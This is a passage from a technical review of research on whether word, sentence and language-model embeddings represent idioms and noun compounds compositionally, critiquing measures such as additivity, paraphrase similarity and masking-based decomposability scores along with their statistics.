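They describe this as consistent with human judgments, which is true only in that the correlations for the commercial models are positive. A correlation of 0.28 means the cosines account for about 8% of the variation in how predictable people find the compounds. A score this weakly correlated with human ratings would rank many idioms wrongly.

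The cosines correlate more strongly with how much meaning the second word retains than with how much the first word does. People also judge that second words retain slightly more of their meaning, with an average rating of 0.69 against 0.64 for first words on a scale from 0 to 1. But a higher average rating doesn't by itself produce a higher correlation, so the models may be especially sensitive to whether the second word is literal.

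BERT's near-zero correlations reflect the choice of vector more than BERT itself. The transparency ratings appear to be the same ones that Buijtelaar and Pezzelle used, and the BERT scores in that study matched the ratings much better, even when the compounds were given without surrounding sentences. Nagar and colleagues suggest that BERT does badly because it is bidirectional, because it learned by filling in hidden words, or because its tokenizer breaks compounds up, but all three were also true of the BERT models that Buijtelaar and Pezzelle tested. The use of the start token's vector is a more likely cause, since BERT's original training does little to make that vector summarize the meaning of a single word.

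Nagar and colleagues also combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns to make phrases with no idioms among them, such as "red ball" and "metal papaya". Addition did better on these phrases than on the compounds in all three commercial models, with average cosines of 0.921 for Google, 0.893 for Mistral and 0.703 for OpenAI. A measure of compositionality should score literal phrases higher, as happened here. But these phrases also differ from the compounds because they are written with a space and use a few very common kinds of word, so their literal meanings may not explain the higher scores.

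In Google's and Mistral's models, the vector for "red ball" was closer to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" than to the vector for either word alone or for "color of ball is red". Only the vector for "red-colored ball" was closer than the sum. Addition therefore captures something about the combination, at least when an adjective just adds a property to a noun. Which word had more influence varied from phrase to phrase. In Mistral's model, "magenta" and "watermelon" tended to dominate their phrases, while "black" and "dog" did not, so a single pair of weights can't be right for every phrase.

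### Adding up the concepts in a sentence

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues test whether a sentence's vector is the sum of one vector for each labelled concept in the sentence, rather than each word. They used 2,458 sentences from conversations with virtual assistants, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre".

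They first checked that the vectors contain information about the concepts, using canonical correlation analysis. Let A be a table with one row per sentence and a 1 or 0 for each concept, and let U be a table of the sentences' vectors. The method finds weights w for the concepts and z for the vector coordinates that make

corr(Aw, Uz)

as large as possible. It then looks for further pairs of weights, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With so many weights to adjust, the method will find some correlation even in meaningless data, so Guo and colleagues repeated it 100 times with the rows of A shuffled. For both SBERT, a small sentence-embedding model, and an OpenAI model, the real correlations were significantly higher than the shuffled ones (p < 0.01). They left out Llama 2 because of the size of its vectors. These have 4,096 coordinates, more than the number of sentences, so the method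 could find a perfect correlation with any labels.

A correlation doesn't show that concepts add up in new combinations. The second part of the study tests this directly:

1. Group the sentences by their combination of concepts and average the vectors in each group. This gives 90 average vectors.
2. Set one combination aside.
3. Use the other 89 to find a vector for each concept, choosing them so that their sums come as close as possible to the averages.
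4. Add the vectors for the concepts in the missing combination to predict its average.
5. Compute the cosine between the prediction and the true average, and check whether the true average is among the five vectors nearest to the prediction.

They repeated this for every combination, then ran the whole procedure again with shuffled labels. The last column below rescales the cosines as in the toy example, so 0 means no better than shuffled labels and 1 means perfect.

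| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | In nearest five | In nearest five, shuffled | Rescaled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% | 0.65 |

The predictions are far better than chance, so these vectors are partly additive even for new combinations. The ranking of models by additivity depends on the measure. Llama 2 has the highest rescaled cosine, but it has the smallest gap between real and shuffled cosines and is the worst at finding the right combination.

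Guo and colleagues report that additivity in SBERT peaks in the middle layers and drops abruptly at the last one. The raw cosine falls from 0.941 to 0.776 between layers 5 and 6, but the shuffled cosine falls further, from 0.827 to 0.487, so the rescaled cosine drops only from 0.66 to 0.56. Retrieval changes little, from 59% at layer 0 to a peak of 66% at layer 4 and back to 59% at layer 6. That seven-point difference is about six of the 90 combinations and could easily be chance.

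Layer 0 vectors are averages of the tokens' starting vectors, before any attention, so they are additive by construction. They do as well at retrieval as the final layer's vectors. Much of the additivity may therefore come from the words that tend to accompany each concept, such as "movie" in requests that mention a theater, without the model having to represent how the concepts combine.

The study's results for BERT during training support the same conclusion. They come from MultiBERTs, a set of retrained BERT models with copies saved before and during training.

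| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Rescaled cosine | In nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9884 | 0.9882 | 0.02 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.47 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.47 | 44% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.49 | 48% |

On the rescaled cosine, nearly all of the increase in additivity comes in the first 20,000 training steps, although Guo and colleagues conclude that additivity increases steadily with training. Retrieval is hardly better after two million steps than before training. The untrained model has the highest raw cosine, but only because its vectors are nearly identical. They still differ enough that the right combination is among the nearest five 44% of the time, about ten times the rate for shuffled labels.

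"Zoodough" lacked an untrained comparison like this one, which partly supports the claim about architecture. A transformer with random weights can preserve enough information about its input words for their contributions to add up to some extent. Training spreads the vectors out and makes the pattern much stronger relative to how crowded they are. The experiment tested concepts in sentences, so it doesn't establish how much of either effect applies to compounds.

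Addition worked less well for the parts of single words. Guo and colleagues predicted word2vec vectors for 278 words from their roots and suffixes, as in "weight" + "y" + "ly" for "weightily". The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.44, which was better than every shuffled version but left most of each vector unexplained.

They suggest that the errors left over by addition can help identify meanings that don't combine in a simple way, but they didn't compare the errors with idioms or human ratings. Some of the errors could simply come from missing labels. As they acknowledge, a theater's name can reveal its location even when the sentence doesn't have the "location" label, and the resulting error would look like a failure of composition.

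### Additive spaces and exceptions

A space's average additivity does not determine how well it distinguishes idioms from literal compounds. If every literal compound had a cosine of 0.99 with the sum of its words and every idiom had 0.98, the space would be almost perfectly additive, and the cosines would still identify every idiom. If the cosines averaged 0.6 and varied at random, the space would be much less additive, and the cosines would not help identify idioms. In the results of Nagar and colleagues, addition gives a much higher average cosine in Google's model than in OpenAI's (0.85 against 0.61), but the correlations with transparency are similar (0.39 and 0.34). BERT has the highest average cosine but no useful correlation with transparency.

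A score for idioms therefore has to compare phrases with each other. Wold and colleagues' ratio ε compares how far a sentence's vector moves when a synonym replaces a compound's original word ("black box" to "dark box") with how far it moves when one synonym replaces another ("dark box" to "dim box"). If a model gives "black box" a special meaning, the first swap should move the vector more. In the table, 50% means no difference, and higher figures mean that replacing the original word has the larger effect.

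| Model | Compositional | Partly compositional | Idiomatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, start token | 50.7% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| ModernBERT, start token | 43.1% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| UAE | 44.4% | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| E5 | 42.0% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 | 62.2% | 72.6% | 78.8% |

Wold and colleagues call Qwen3 "anti-compositional" because even its literal compounds are well above 50%. But for finding idioms, the overall level matters less than the gap between idiomatic and literal compounds. Qwen3's gap is 17 percentage points, the same as for UAE, which they classify as aligned with human judgments.

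UAE, a text-embedding model built on BERT, has a gap about five times as large as BERT's. The extra training may not be the only reason, because UAE also has about three times as many parameters as the BERT model in the table. But both models use the same bidirectional design, so the design is probably not what prevents BERT from marking idioms.

These percentages describe whole classes of compounds, so they don't show how reliably the measure would pick out a single idiom. The original compounds also tend to be more common than the versions with synonyms, and the size of this gap may differ between idioms and literal compounds. Wold and colleagues point out that their statistical test doesn't remove an effect of frequency.

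## Swapping an expression for a paraphrase

Wold and colleagues' ratio can show that a model treats "black box" differently from "dark box", but not that its vector for "black box" reflects the right meaning. Comparing the idiom with a paraphrase tests this more directly. To make this comparison, He and colleagues built NCIMP, a set of 32,200 sentences. In most of the models they tested, compounds were no closer on average to their paraphrases than to word-by-word replacements, which often lose the meaning. The way they compared the vectors explains some of this result, but probably not all of it.

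### Five versions of a sentence

NCIMP covers the same 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds as the token-level ratings of Garcia and colleagues. Each compound appears in three natural sentences and two neutral ones, such as "This is an eager beaver", which give almost no clue to its meaning. Every sentence comes in 14 versions:

- the original
- one with a paraphrase of the whole compound
- five with a synonym for each word
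- two with only one of the compound's words
- five with a random pair of words of similar frequency

The people who rated the compounds also supplied the paraphrases. The table shows one version of each kind and the effect to expect if a model represents the compound's meaning. The random pair is the one He and colleagues give for "police car".

| Version | Sentence | Expected similarity to the original | Expected correlation with compositionality ratings |
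|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Eric was being an eager beaver and left work late. | | |
| Paraphrase | Eric was being a hard worker and left work late. | High for all compounds | None |
| Word-by-word synonyms | Eric was being a restless rodent and left work late. | High only for compositional compounds | Strong |
| One word | Eric was being a beaver and left work late. | High if the word keeps its meaning | Some |
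| Random pair | Eric was being a supermarket city and left work late. | Low for all compounds | None |

The paraphrase ("financial assistance") and the word-by-word replacement ("budgetary assistance") both roughly preserve the meaning of a literal compound such as "economic aid", but only a paraphrase does so for "eager beaver".

The same group had used a smaller version of this design in *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models* (Garcia et al., 2021) and concluded that ELMo, BERT and some of BERT's variants do not yet represent idiomaticity accurately.

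### Affinity and Scaled Similarity

He and colleagues define two measures. Affinity is the difference between two cosine similarities:

Affinity = Sim(paraphrase, compound) − Sim(alternative, compound)

A positive Affinity means that the paraphrase is closer to the original expression than the alternative is. If the alternative is the word-by-word replacement, Affinity should be high for idioms and near zero for literal compounds, where both replacements fit, so it should correlate negatively with the compositionality ratings. If the alternative is a random pair, Affinity should be high for every compound.

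Scaled Similarity is the rescaling from the toy example near the start, (s − b) / (1 − b), where s is a compound's similarity to a replacement and b is its similarity to its own random pairs. Suppose, using invented numbers, one model gives a paraphrase a similarity of 0.90 and a random pair 0.80, while another gives them 0.60 and 0.20. The Affinities are 0.10 and 0.40, but the Scaled Similarity is 0.50 in both models, because each paraphrase's similarity is halfway between the random pair's similarity and a perfect match of 1.

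Because the baseline differs between compounds, rescaling can change how the compounds rank and therefore how well their scores correlate with human ratings. It also magnifies small differences when the baseline is high. If the random pair scores 0.92, a paraphrase that scores 0.90 has a Scaled Similarity of −0.25, and one that scores 0.94 has +0.25.

### Word overlap in whole sentences

The study covers two static models, Word2Vec and GloVe, and six that take context into account: ELMo (built from LSTMs), BERT, three multilingual relatives of BERT, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. For the transformers, He and colleagues averaged the last four layers. They first compared whole sentences, representing each as the average of its token vectors.

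For natural English sentences, the average similarity between the original and the version with a paraphrase ranged from 0.974 to 0.996, depending on the model. Random pairs scored almost as high, from 0.966 to 0.995, so the high paraphrase scores mean little on their own.

Most of each sentence doesn't change, which explains the high scores. Suppose that every word's vector has the same length and is at right angles to all the others. Replacing two words in a sentence of n words then gives a cosine of

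(n − 2) / n

This is 0.60 for a five-word sentence, the length of the neutral sentences, and 0.91 for a 23-word sentence, about the average length of the natural ones. Real word vectors are usually more alike than this, so the actual cosines are higher. For random pairs, the correlation between sentence length and similarity ranged from 0.62 in Llama 2 to 0.88 in GloVe. A whole-sentence cosine therefore mostly measures how many words the two sentences share.

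Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, had already found that word overlap can make models look better than they are. They tested five transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity of meaning. On the full set, the cosines between phrase vectors agreed well with the human ratings.

The next test used only the 410 pairs made of the same two words in opposite orders. People rated the similarity of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812, but that of "law school" and "school law" at only 0.382. Averaging fixed word vectors would give both phrases in each pair the same vector, so a model can do well only by representing how the words combine. The correlations with people's ratings often fell to about zero. Placing the phrases in sentences helped, but the best correlation was still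 below 0.3.

Cosine similarity might be too crude to detect what the models represent, so Yu and Ettinger also trained a small neural network to recognise paraphrases from the two phrases' vectors. It did very well until they made every pair share exactly half its words. It then had to accept "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase of "communication infrastructure", for example, but reject "data infrastructure". Accuracy fell to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. When the phrases appeared in sentences, it was about 60% at best.

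These results are strong evidence that the earlier scores depended on shared words, but weaker evidence about idioms, because Yu and Ettinger did not choose the phrases for how idiomatic they are. Reversed phrases such as "control arms" are also odd, so people may have found them hard to rate.

### Comparing only the compounds

He and colleagues next compared only the vectors of the compound and its replacement, taken from within their sentences, to exclude the unchanged words. The table gives the average similarities for English compounds in natural sentences. It leaves out Portuguese because the published averages for random pairs in natural sentences duplicate those for word-by-word synonyms, presumably through a copying error.

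| Model | Paraphrase | Word-by-word synonyms | One word | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.517 | 0.524 | 0.840 | 0.419 |
| GloVe | 0.551 | 0.569 | 0.835 | 0.413 |
| ELMo | 0.714 | 0.759 | 0.859 | 0.674 |
| Multilingual SBERT | 0.591 | 0.659 | 0.815 | 0.479 |
| BERT | 0.816 | 0.780 | 0.849 | 0.746 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.922 | 0.879 |
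| Llama 2 | 0.702 | 0.668 | 0.828 | 0.631 |

In six of the eight models, all except BERT and Llama 2, the word-by-word synonyms are at least slightly closer to the compound than the true paraphrase is. In multilingual DistilBERT, even random pairs are closer than paraphrases.

The published average Affinities have the same signs as the differences in this table but are about half as large. The two should be equal by definition if they cover the same compounds, so their exact size is uncertain.

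He et al. also treat the high scores for single words as a fault in the models. This criticism is unfair, at least for static models, because the average of two word vectors has a high cosine similarity with either word, whatever the compound means.

The correlations with human ratings are further from what He and colleagues expected. A dash marks a correlation that was not significant.

| Model | Similarity to paraphrase | Similarity to word-by-word synonyms |
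|---|---|---|
| Expected | None | Strong and positive |
| Word2Vec | 0.62 | – |
| GloVe | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| ELMo | 0.60 | – |
| Multilingual SBERT | 0.66 | – |
| BERT | 0.39 | −0.40 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The more idiomatic a compound is, the further its vector tends to be from that of its paraphrase. In most models, it makes little difference to the vector whether a word-by-word replacement preserves the meaning.

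The static models are a useful comparison because they cannot represent these idioms. They average the vectors for "grey" and "matter" to get the vector for "grey matter", whereas Cordeiro and colleagues had trained a separate vector for each compound. Word2Vec's correlation of 0.62 is therefore what to expect when the idiomatic meaning is missing. ELMo and the three multilingual models have correlations close to 0.62, which is the study's best evidence that their compound vectors mostly reflect the separate words.

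Sentence context also made little difference. In multilingual SBERT, for example, the average similarity to the paraphrase was 0.591 in natural sentences and 0.577 in neutral ones.

Scaled Similarity raises BERT's correlation with the ratings from 0.39 to 0.63, but much of this rise probably comes from the random pairs it uses as a baseline. In BERT, a compound's similarity to random pairs correlates with the ratings at −0.58, which means that idiomatic compounds are closer to random pairs than literal compounds are. Rescaling therefore lowers the idioms' scores further. The random pairs are unrelated in meaning to the compounds, so some other property, perhaps frequency, must explain the difference.

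### "Grey matter" and "brain"

He and colleagues also give results for individual compounds. The table compares "grey matter" with "eager beaver". For "grey matter", the paraphrase is "brain" and the word-by-word replacement is "silvery material".

| Model | Brain | Silvery material | Random pair | Hard worker | Restless rodent | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
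| GloVe | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| ELMo | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Multilingual SBERT | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

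In every model except Llama 2, "grey matter" is less similar to "brain" than to a random pair. Word2Vec's published Scaled Similarity for "brain" is 0.11, but this must be an error, because the formula gives a negative number whenever the random pair is closer.

Llama 2 places the paraphrase closest for both idioms and for the other four compounds that He and colleagues analyse this way. But it does better on these six than it does overall. Across all the English compounds, the paraphrase's average lead over the word-by-word synonyms is only 0.03.

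BERT's Affinities are highest for literal compounds such as "video game" and "parking lot", and the highest-ranked idiom, "box office", comes 53rd. Seven of the ten lowest values belong to idioms, and "grey matter" has the lowest of all. A model that represented the idioms well should produce roughly the reverse order.

Awkward synonyms may explain some of this. The word-by-word replacement for "research lab" is "investigation workplace", so it isn't surprising that the paraphrase "research facility" is closer to the original phrase. Awkward synonyms don't explain the low Affinities of the idioms, though.

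### Paraphrases that share a word with the compound

Some of the paraphrases, such as "research facility" and "alcoholic courage" (for "Dutch courage"), repeat one of the compound's words. Sharing one word out of two gives a cosine of 0.5 even if the vectors of different words are all at right angles. Literal compounds are more likely to have such paraphrases, because at least one of their words keeps its usual meaning. This alone could make similarity to the paraphrase rise with compositionality.

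He and colleagues therefore removed these compounds and recalculated the correlations. The table gives the results for English compounds in natural sentences. The Affinity columns compare the paraphrase with the word-by-word synonyms.

| Model | Scaled Similarity, all compounds | Scaled Similarity, no shared words | Affinity, all compounds | Affinity, no shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
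| GloVe | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| ELMo | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Multilingual SBERT | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| BERT | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.17 | – |

They describe the new results as compatible with the old ones. This is reasonable for seven of the models, where shared words explain only part of the correlation, but in Llama 2 most of the correlation disappears. Removing mainly literal compounds also narrows the range of ratings, which tends to lower any correlation, so the table may exaggerate the effect of shared words.

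Scaled Similarity is expected to show no correlation, and Llama 2's weak correlations are closer to that. They are still hard to interpret, because a measure that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly. Affinity is expected to correlate negatively, but it doesn't in Llama 2.

He and colleagues say the best test would use all the compounds with new paraphrases that share no words, which would need more human annotation. Some of the material may already exist. For each English compound, Garcia and colleagues collected an average of 5.4 paraphrases that people had suggested for more than one of the compound's sentences.

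Even with new paraphrases, idioms and literal compounds would differ in a subtler way. "Financial assistance" shares no words with "economic aid", but each of its words is close in meaning to one in the compound, whereas "brain" is not close in meaning to "grey". If a vector recorded both an idiom's meaning and its individual words, it would still be further from its paraphrase than a literal compound's vector would be. Recording individual words is useful to a language model because the exact wording helps predict what comes next. A low similarity therefore shows that an idiom and its paraphrase differ overall, but not that the idiom's meaning is missing from its vector. Interventions on hidden states can test for that meaning more directly.

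### Problems with averaging and with the paraphrases

Averaging puts one-word paraphrases at a disadvantage. Suppose any two different words have a cosine of 0.3 and all vectors have the same length. The average of two words then has a cosine of 0.46 with the average of two unrelated words, but only 0.37 with a single unrelated word. "Brain" would therefore score lower than "silvery material" and the random pair even if all three were equally unrelated to the expression. If idioms have one-word paraphrases more often than literal compounds do, this would also add to the correlation with human ratings. Paraphrase length can't explain every result, because "hard worker" has two words and still scores below the random pair in six of the eight models.

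The random pairs may have another advantage, because they match the compound in frequency and the paraphrases don't. Some pairs may also not be fully random. The published example for "front man" is "battlefront serviceman", which looks like a word-by-word replacement. If this is more than a labelling mistake, the baseline is too high for some compounds.

Averaging is a further problem in Llama 2 because the hidden state for "eager" cannot reflect the word after it. Suppose "beaver" and "worker" had identical hidden states, both representing a keen worker, and the hidden states for "eager" and "hard" were at right angles to that state and to each other. If all these vectors had equal length, the averages for "eager beaver" and "hard worker" would have a cosine of only 0.5. He and colleagues report similar results with several other ways of pooling, but they don't list the last token alone,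 which would be the obvious choice for Llama 2.

To check whether a few dominant dimensions were distorting the cosines, He and colleagues standardised the vectors and recalculated the similarities between English compounds and their paraphrases. The new similarities correlated with the old ones at 0.94 or higher in natural sentences, so the order of the compounds barely changed. They did this only for the paraphrases, so the check doesn't show whether random pairs would still score higher than "brain".

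The test also assumes that the paraphrases are equally good for idioms and literal compounds. "Hard worker" leaves out the slightly mocking tone of "eager beaver", whereas "financial assistance" means almost the same as "economic aid". The right paraphrase can depend on the sentence. Garcia and colleagues' raters paraphrased "black box" as "flight recorder" in one sentence and "unknown process" in another, while He and colleagues appear to use one paraphrase per compound. Their study has no human ratings of how close each compound is to its paraphrase. If people also found the paraphrases of idioms less exact, some correlation with compositionality would be correct.

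Context can also make a bad replacement seem better. Someone who read that Eric was being a restless rodent and left work late might guess he was busy or fidgety. A model that moved "restless rodent" towards "eager beaver" in this sentence might be using the context sensibly. The results are similar for the neutral sentences, which provide no such help, so this is probably a minor problem.

### Newer models

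The newest model that He and colleagues tested on NCIMP was Llama 2, from 2023, so their results are indirect evidence about current models. A few other findings suggest that models may not always represent idioms so poorly.

One comes from their own study, which included OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 in the whole-sentence comparison. In natural English sentences, its similarity scores correlated with human ratings at 0.21 for the word-by-word version and 0.37 for the one-word version. Both are in the expected direction, though the first is weak. It was the only model with a positive correlation for the word-by-word version in both languages and both types of sentence. However, it passed only part of the test, because its correlation for the paraphrase was 0.41, where there should have been none.

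This fits Wold and colleagues' results for text-embedding models. Training a model to place similar texts close together may improve how it represents idioms, or may only make its representations of them easier to detect with cosine similarity.

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) reverses the comparison by starting from the meaning. It measures how close "a piece of cake" is to the sentence "That was easy" at each layer, and does the same for versions with a near-synonym, such as "slice" in place of "piece". By layer 4, the idiom's cosine similarity to that sentence is about 0.6, while the altered versions stay below about 0.45. In later layers, the similarities rise together.

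In this example, a small change in wording moves the vector away from the idiomatic meaning, as it should. The altered versions keep most of the original words, so word overlap can't easily explain the difference. But the comparison was used in selecting idioms that the model recognises, so it can't show how often models represent idioms this well.

He and colleagues suggest using questions to test chatbots whose hidden states are not available. One of their five examples asks what kind of workplace would suit someone who wanted to "kill two birds in one stone". GPT-3 answered a slaughterhouse, while ChatGPT 4 answered a multi-tasking environment. ChatGPT 4 interpreted all five idioms correctly and GPT-3 none. Five questions are too few to measure the improvement, and good answers don't show what the vectors would look like.

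Many of the problems with these tests arise because paraphrases and synonyms introduce new words. Mi and colleagues avoid new words by masking an idiom's own words one at a time.

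## Masking one word of an idiom at a time

If a word carries part of an idiom's meaning, hiding that word should change how closely the sentence matches a plain statement of the meaning. Mi and colleagues use this idea to score how decomposable idioms are, then test an old hypothesis about which idioms speakers can rearrange. They find no support for it, but the test is weak because the scores agree only weakly with human ratings and may partly reflect the effect of hiding any word at all.

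### The hypothesis and its rival

Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, separate idioms such as "pull strings", whose parts each carry some of the meaning, from idioms such as "saw logs" (to snore), whose parts don't. According to *The syntactic flexibility of German and English idioms* (Wierzba, Brown and Fanselow, 2024), Nunberg and colleagues argued that the subject of an English passive must be something the sentence can be about. In "pop the question", "the question" stands for a proposal, but in "kick the bucket", "the bucket" doesn't stand for anything, so only "pop the question" should allow the passive. The decomposability hypothesis generalises this to say that the more decomposable an idiom is, the more syntactic change it allows.

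The best-known evidence comes from Gibbs and Nayak (1989), in *Psycholinguistic studies on the syntactic behavior of idioms*. They asked people how close in meaning sentences such as "The bucket was kicked by John" were to paraphrases such as "John died". Decomposable idioms kept more of their meaning when rearranged than nondecomposable ones did.

Later results are mixed. Tabossi, Fanari and Wolf (2008), in *Processing Idiomatic Expressions*, found that speakers agree about decomposability for only a few idioms. Wierzba and colleagues asked people to rate the acceptability of sentences from 1 to 7. The English ratings gave no clear support for the hypothesis. Decomposable idioms averaged higher than non-decomposable ones in the passive (4.33 against 3.19), but also in active sentences (5.08 against 4.47), and the gap in the passive was not significantly larger. With 20 participants and 12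 idioms, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In German, the two kinds of idiom scored almost the same in active sentences (5.68 and 5.66) but differed clearly in the passive (4.26 and 3.14).

"The bucket was kicked" may keep its figurative meaning. In *Passivizability of idioms*, Kyriacou, Conklin and Thompson tracked the eye movements of 60 people reading sentences whose context suggested the figurative meaning. Readers processed passive idioms more easily than control phrases such as "the apple was kicked", even when linguists had classed the idioms as inflexible. This doesn't contradict the lower acceptability ratings, because a passive idiom can sound odd and still be understandable.

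The rival account explains flexibility by usage. On this view, people learn an idiom as a pairing of form and meaning, and how firmly they learn it depends on how often they meet it, how predictable it is and how varied its contexts are. "Kick the bucket" would then resist the passive because people hardly ever hear it that way.

Mi and colleagues use language models as learners trained only on text, so anything a model learns about idioms must come from exposure. This doesn't cleanly separate the two accounts. If speakers do rearrange decomposable idioms more freely, their writing will reflect that, and a model could learn the pattern from exposure alone.

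### From masked words to a score

BERT's vocabulary includes a mask, a special token that stands for a missing word. The score uses it as follows:

1. Take a sentence that contains an idiom, such as "How have you weathered the storm?", and a version with a plain gloss, "How have you succeeded in getting through the difficult situation?"
2. Pool the hidden states of each sentence into one vector and compute the similarity between the two, S.
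3. Replace one token of the idiom with the mask and compute the similarity between the masked sentence and the gloss, Sⱼ.
4. Take the size of the change, Δⱼ = |S − Sⱼ|, as that token's contribution.
5. Repeat for every token in the idiom and combine the contributions into one score.

The study uses 527 pairs covering 382 idioms from IMPLI, a dataset that pairs figurative sentences with glosses. Mi and colleagues tried three ways to measure the similarity, including the cosine and the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. They list the mean, the maximum and two measures of evenness as ways to combine the contributions. The setting that best matched human ratings used the sum, which is not on that list.

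Their worked example compares "rule of thumb", glossed as "general principle", with "food for thought", glossed as "anything that should be thought about".

| Masked word | Change | Masked word | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| rule | 0.0774 | food | 0.0082 |
| of | 0.0663 | for | 0.0105 |
| thumb | 0.0666 | thought | 0.0137 |
| **Sum** | **0.2103** | **Sum** | **0.0324** |

They introduce "food for thought" as more decomposable than "rule of thumb", yet its score is less than a sixth as high. All four of the listed methods for combining the numbers also rank "rule of thumb" first. One pair of idioms can't discredit a measure, but they chose this pair to illustrate it.

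Sentence length may be partly responsible. The "food for thought" sentence has 30 words and the other has 18, and each word counts for less in an average over more words, but this could hardly produce a sixfold difference by itself. Idiom length also affects the sum, because every extra token adds a contribution that can't be negative. In the study, "put someone's heart and soul" stands out as the most decomposable idiom, while "in the saddle" is among the least.

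Taking the absolute value causes a different problem: a word can score highly for obscuring the idiom's meaning. Suppose a sentence's similarity to its gloss is 0.90. If masking a word lowers this to 0.87, the word was probably helping to convey the meaning. If masking a word raises it to 0.93, the word's literal meaning was probably obscuring the idiom's, as "bucket" might in a sentence about death. Both words get a contribution of 0.03. Mi et al. use absolute values so that positive and negative changes don't cancel out.

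### Agreement with human ratings

Ninety of the idioms also have decomposability ratings from Bulkes and Tanner. Raters sorted idioms into decomposable and non-decomposable, and the ratings run from 0.09 for "be a dark horse" to 0.97 for "go back to basics". "Go back to basics" is close to literal, so the ratings may partly measure compositionality rather than decomposability.

The best match was a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in the ratings. It came from the last layer of the large, uncased version of BERT (which ignores capital letters), with the Wasserstein distance and the sum. The published significance level is p = .005, but the usual test gives

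t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.24 × √88 / √(1 − 0.24²) = 2.32

and therefore p ≈ .023.

Even that is too favourable, because 0.24 is the highest of many results. The study covers four versions of BERT and two of ModernBERT, a more recent redesign, with 122 layers in total. With three similarity measures and five ways of combining contributions, that would make 1,830 settings. If the scores were unrelated to the ratings, about 60 independent settings would give an even chance of at least one reaching 0.24. The real settings overlap heavily, so the actual chance is hard to calculate. The published confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.40, doesn't account for selecting the highest result, because it comes from resampling the idioms for that setting alone.

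Mi and colleagues report weak but positive correlations across settings. This is only somewhat reassuring, because settings that share the same sentences and much the same vectors would tend to err in the same direction. A better check would be to write sentences and glosses for some of the other idioms that Bulkes and Tanner rated, and test the best-performing setting on those.

### Measuring syntactic flexibility

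To measure flexibility, Mi et al. searched a large web corpus for each idiom in its base form and in four other constructions. The flexibility score is the entropy of the results,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the idiom's occurrences in each construction. An idiom that occurs in only one construction scores 0, and one that divides evenly between two scores 1. The maximum for five constructions is 2.32. Senaldi, Lebani and Lenci (2017) had earlier used entropy in a similar way to help predict how acceptable people find variations of Italian idioms.

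| "Break somebody's heart" | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Base form | 84,758 | 74.9% |
| Passive ("her heart was broken") | 13,526 | 12.0% |
| With an adverb ("really broke her heart") | 13,092 | 11.6% |
| With an adjective ("broke her poor heart") | 1,719 | 1.5% |
| As a noun ("the breaking of her heart") | 15 | 0.01% |

These counts give an entropy of 1.13. (The published figure, 0.77, uses natural logarithms and rounded shares.) Nearly a third of the entropy comes from adverbs placed before the verb, which leave the idiom intact. For example, "finally kicked the bucket" would raise the entropy of "kick the bucket" without showing that the idiom can be rearranged. The searches also match words rather than meanings, so they count literal uses of the phrase. Entropy reflects how often writers choose a construction, which may differ from how acceptable it is.

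### Decomposability, flexibility and frequency

If the hypothesis is right, more decomposable idioms should have higher entropy. Across models and layers, the correlations were small and often negative, and the strongest was −0.16. The negative results were most consistent in early layers, especially layer 2. The best match with human ratings came from the last layer of one model, and Mi and colleagues also used that setting to examine each type of idiom separately. The counts are of sentences, so some idioms appear more than once.

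| Type of idiom | Sentences | Correlation with flexibility | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb phrase | 284 | −0.02 | 0.68 |
| Prepositional phrase | 127 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Noun phrase | 85 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Adjective phrase | 15 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Adverb phrase | 10 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

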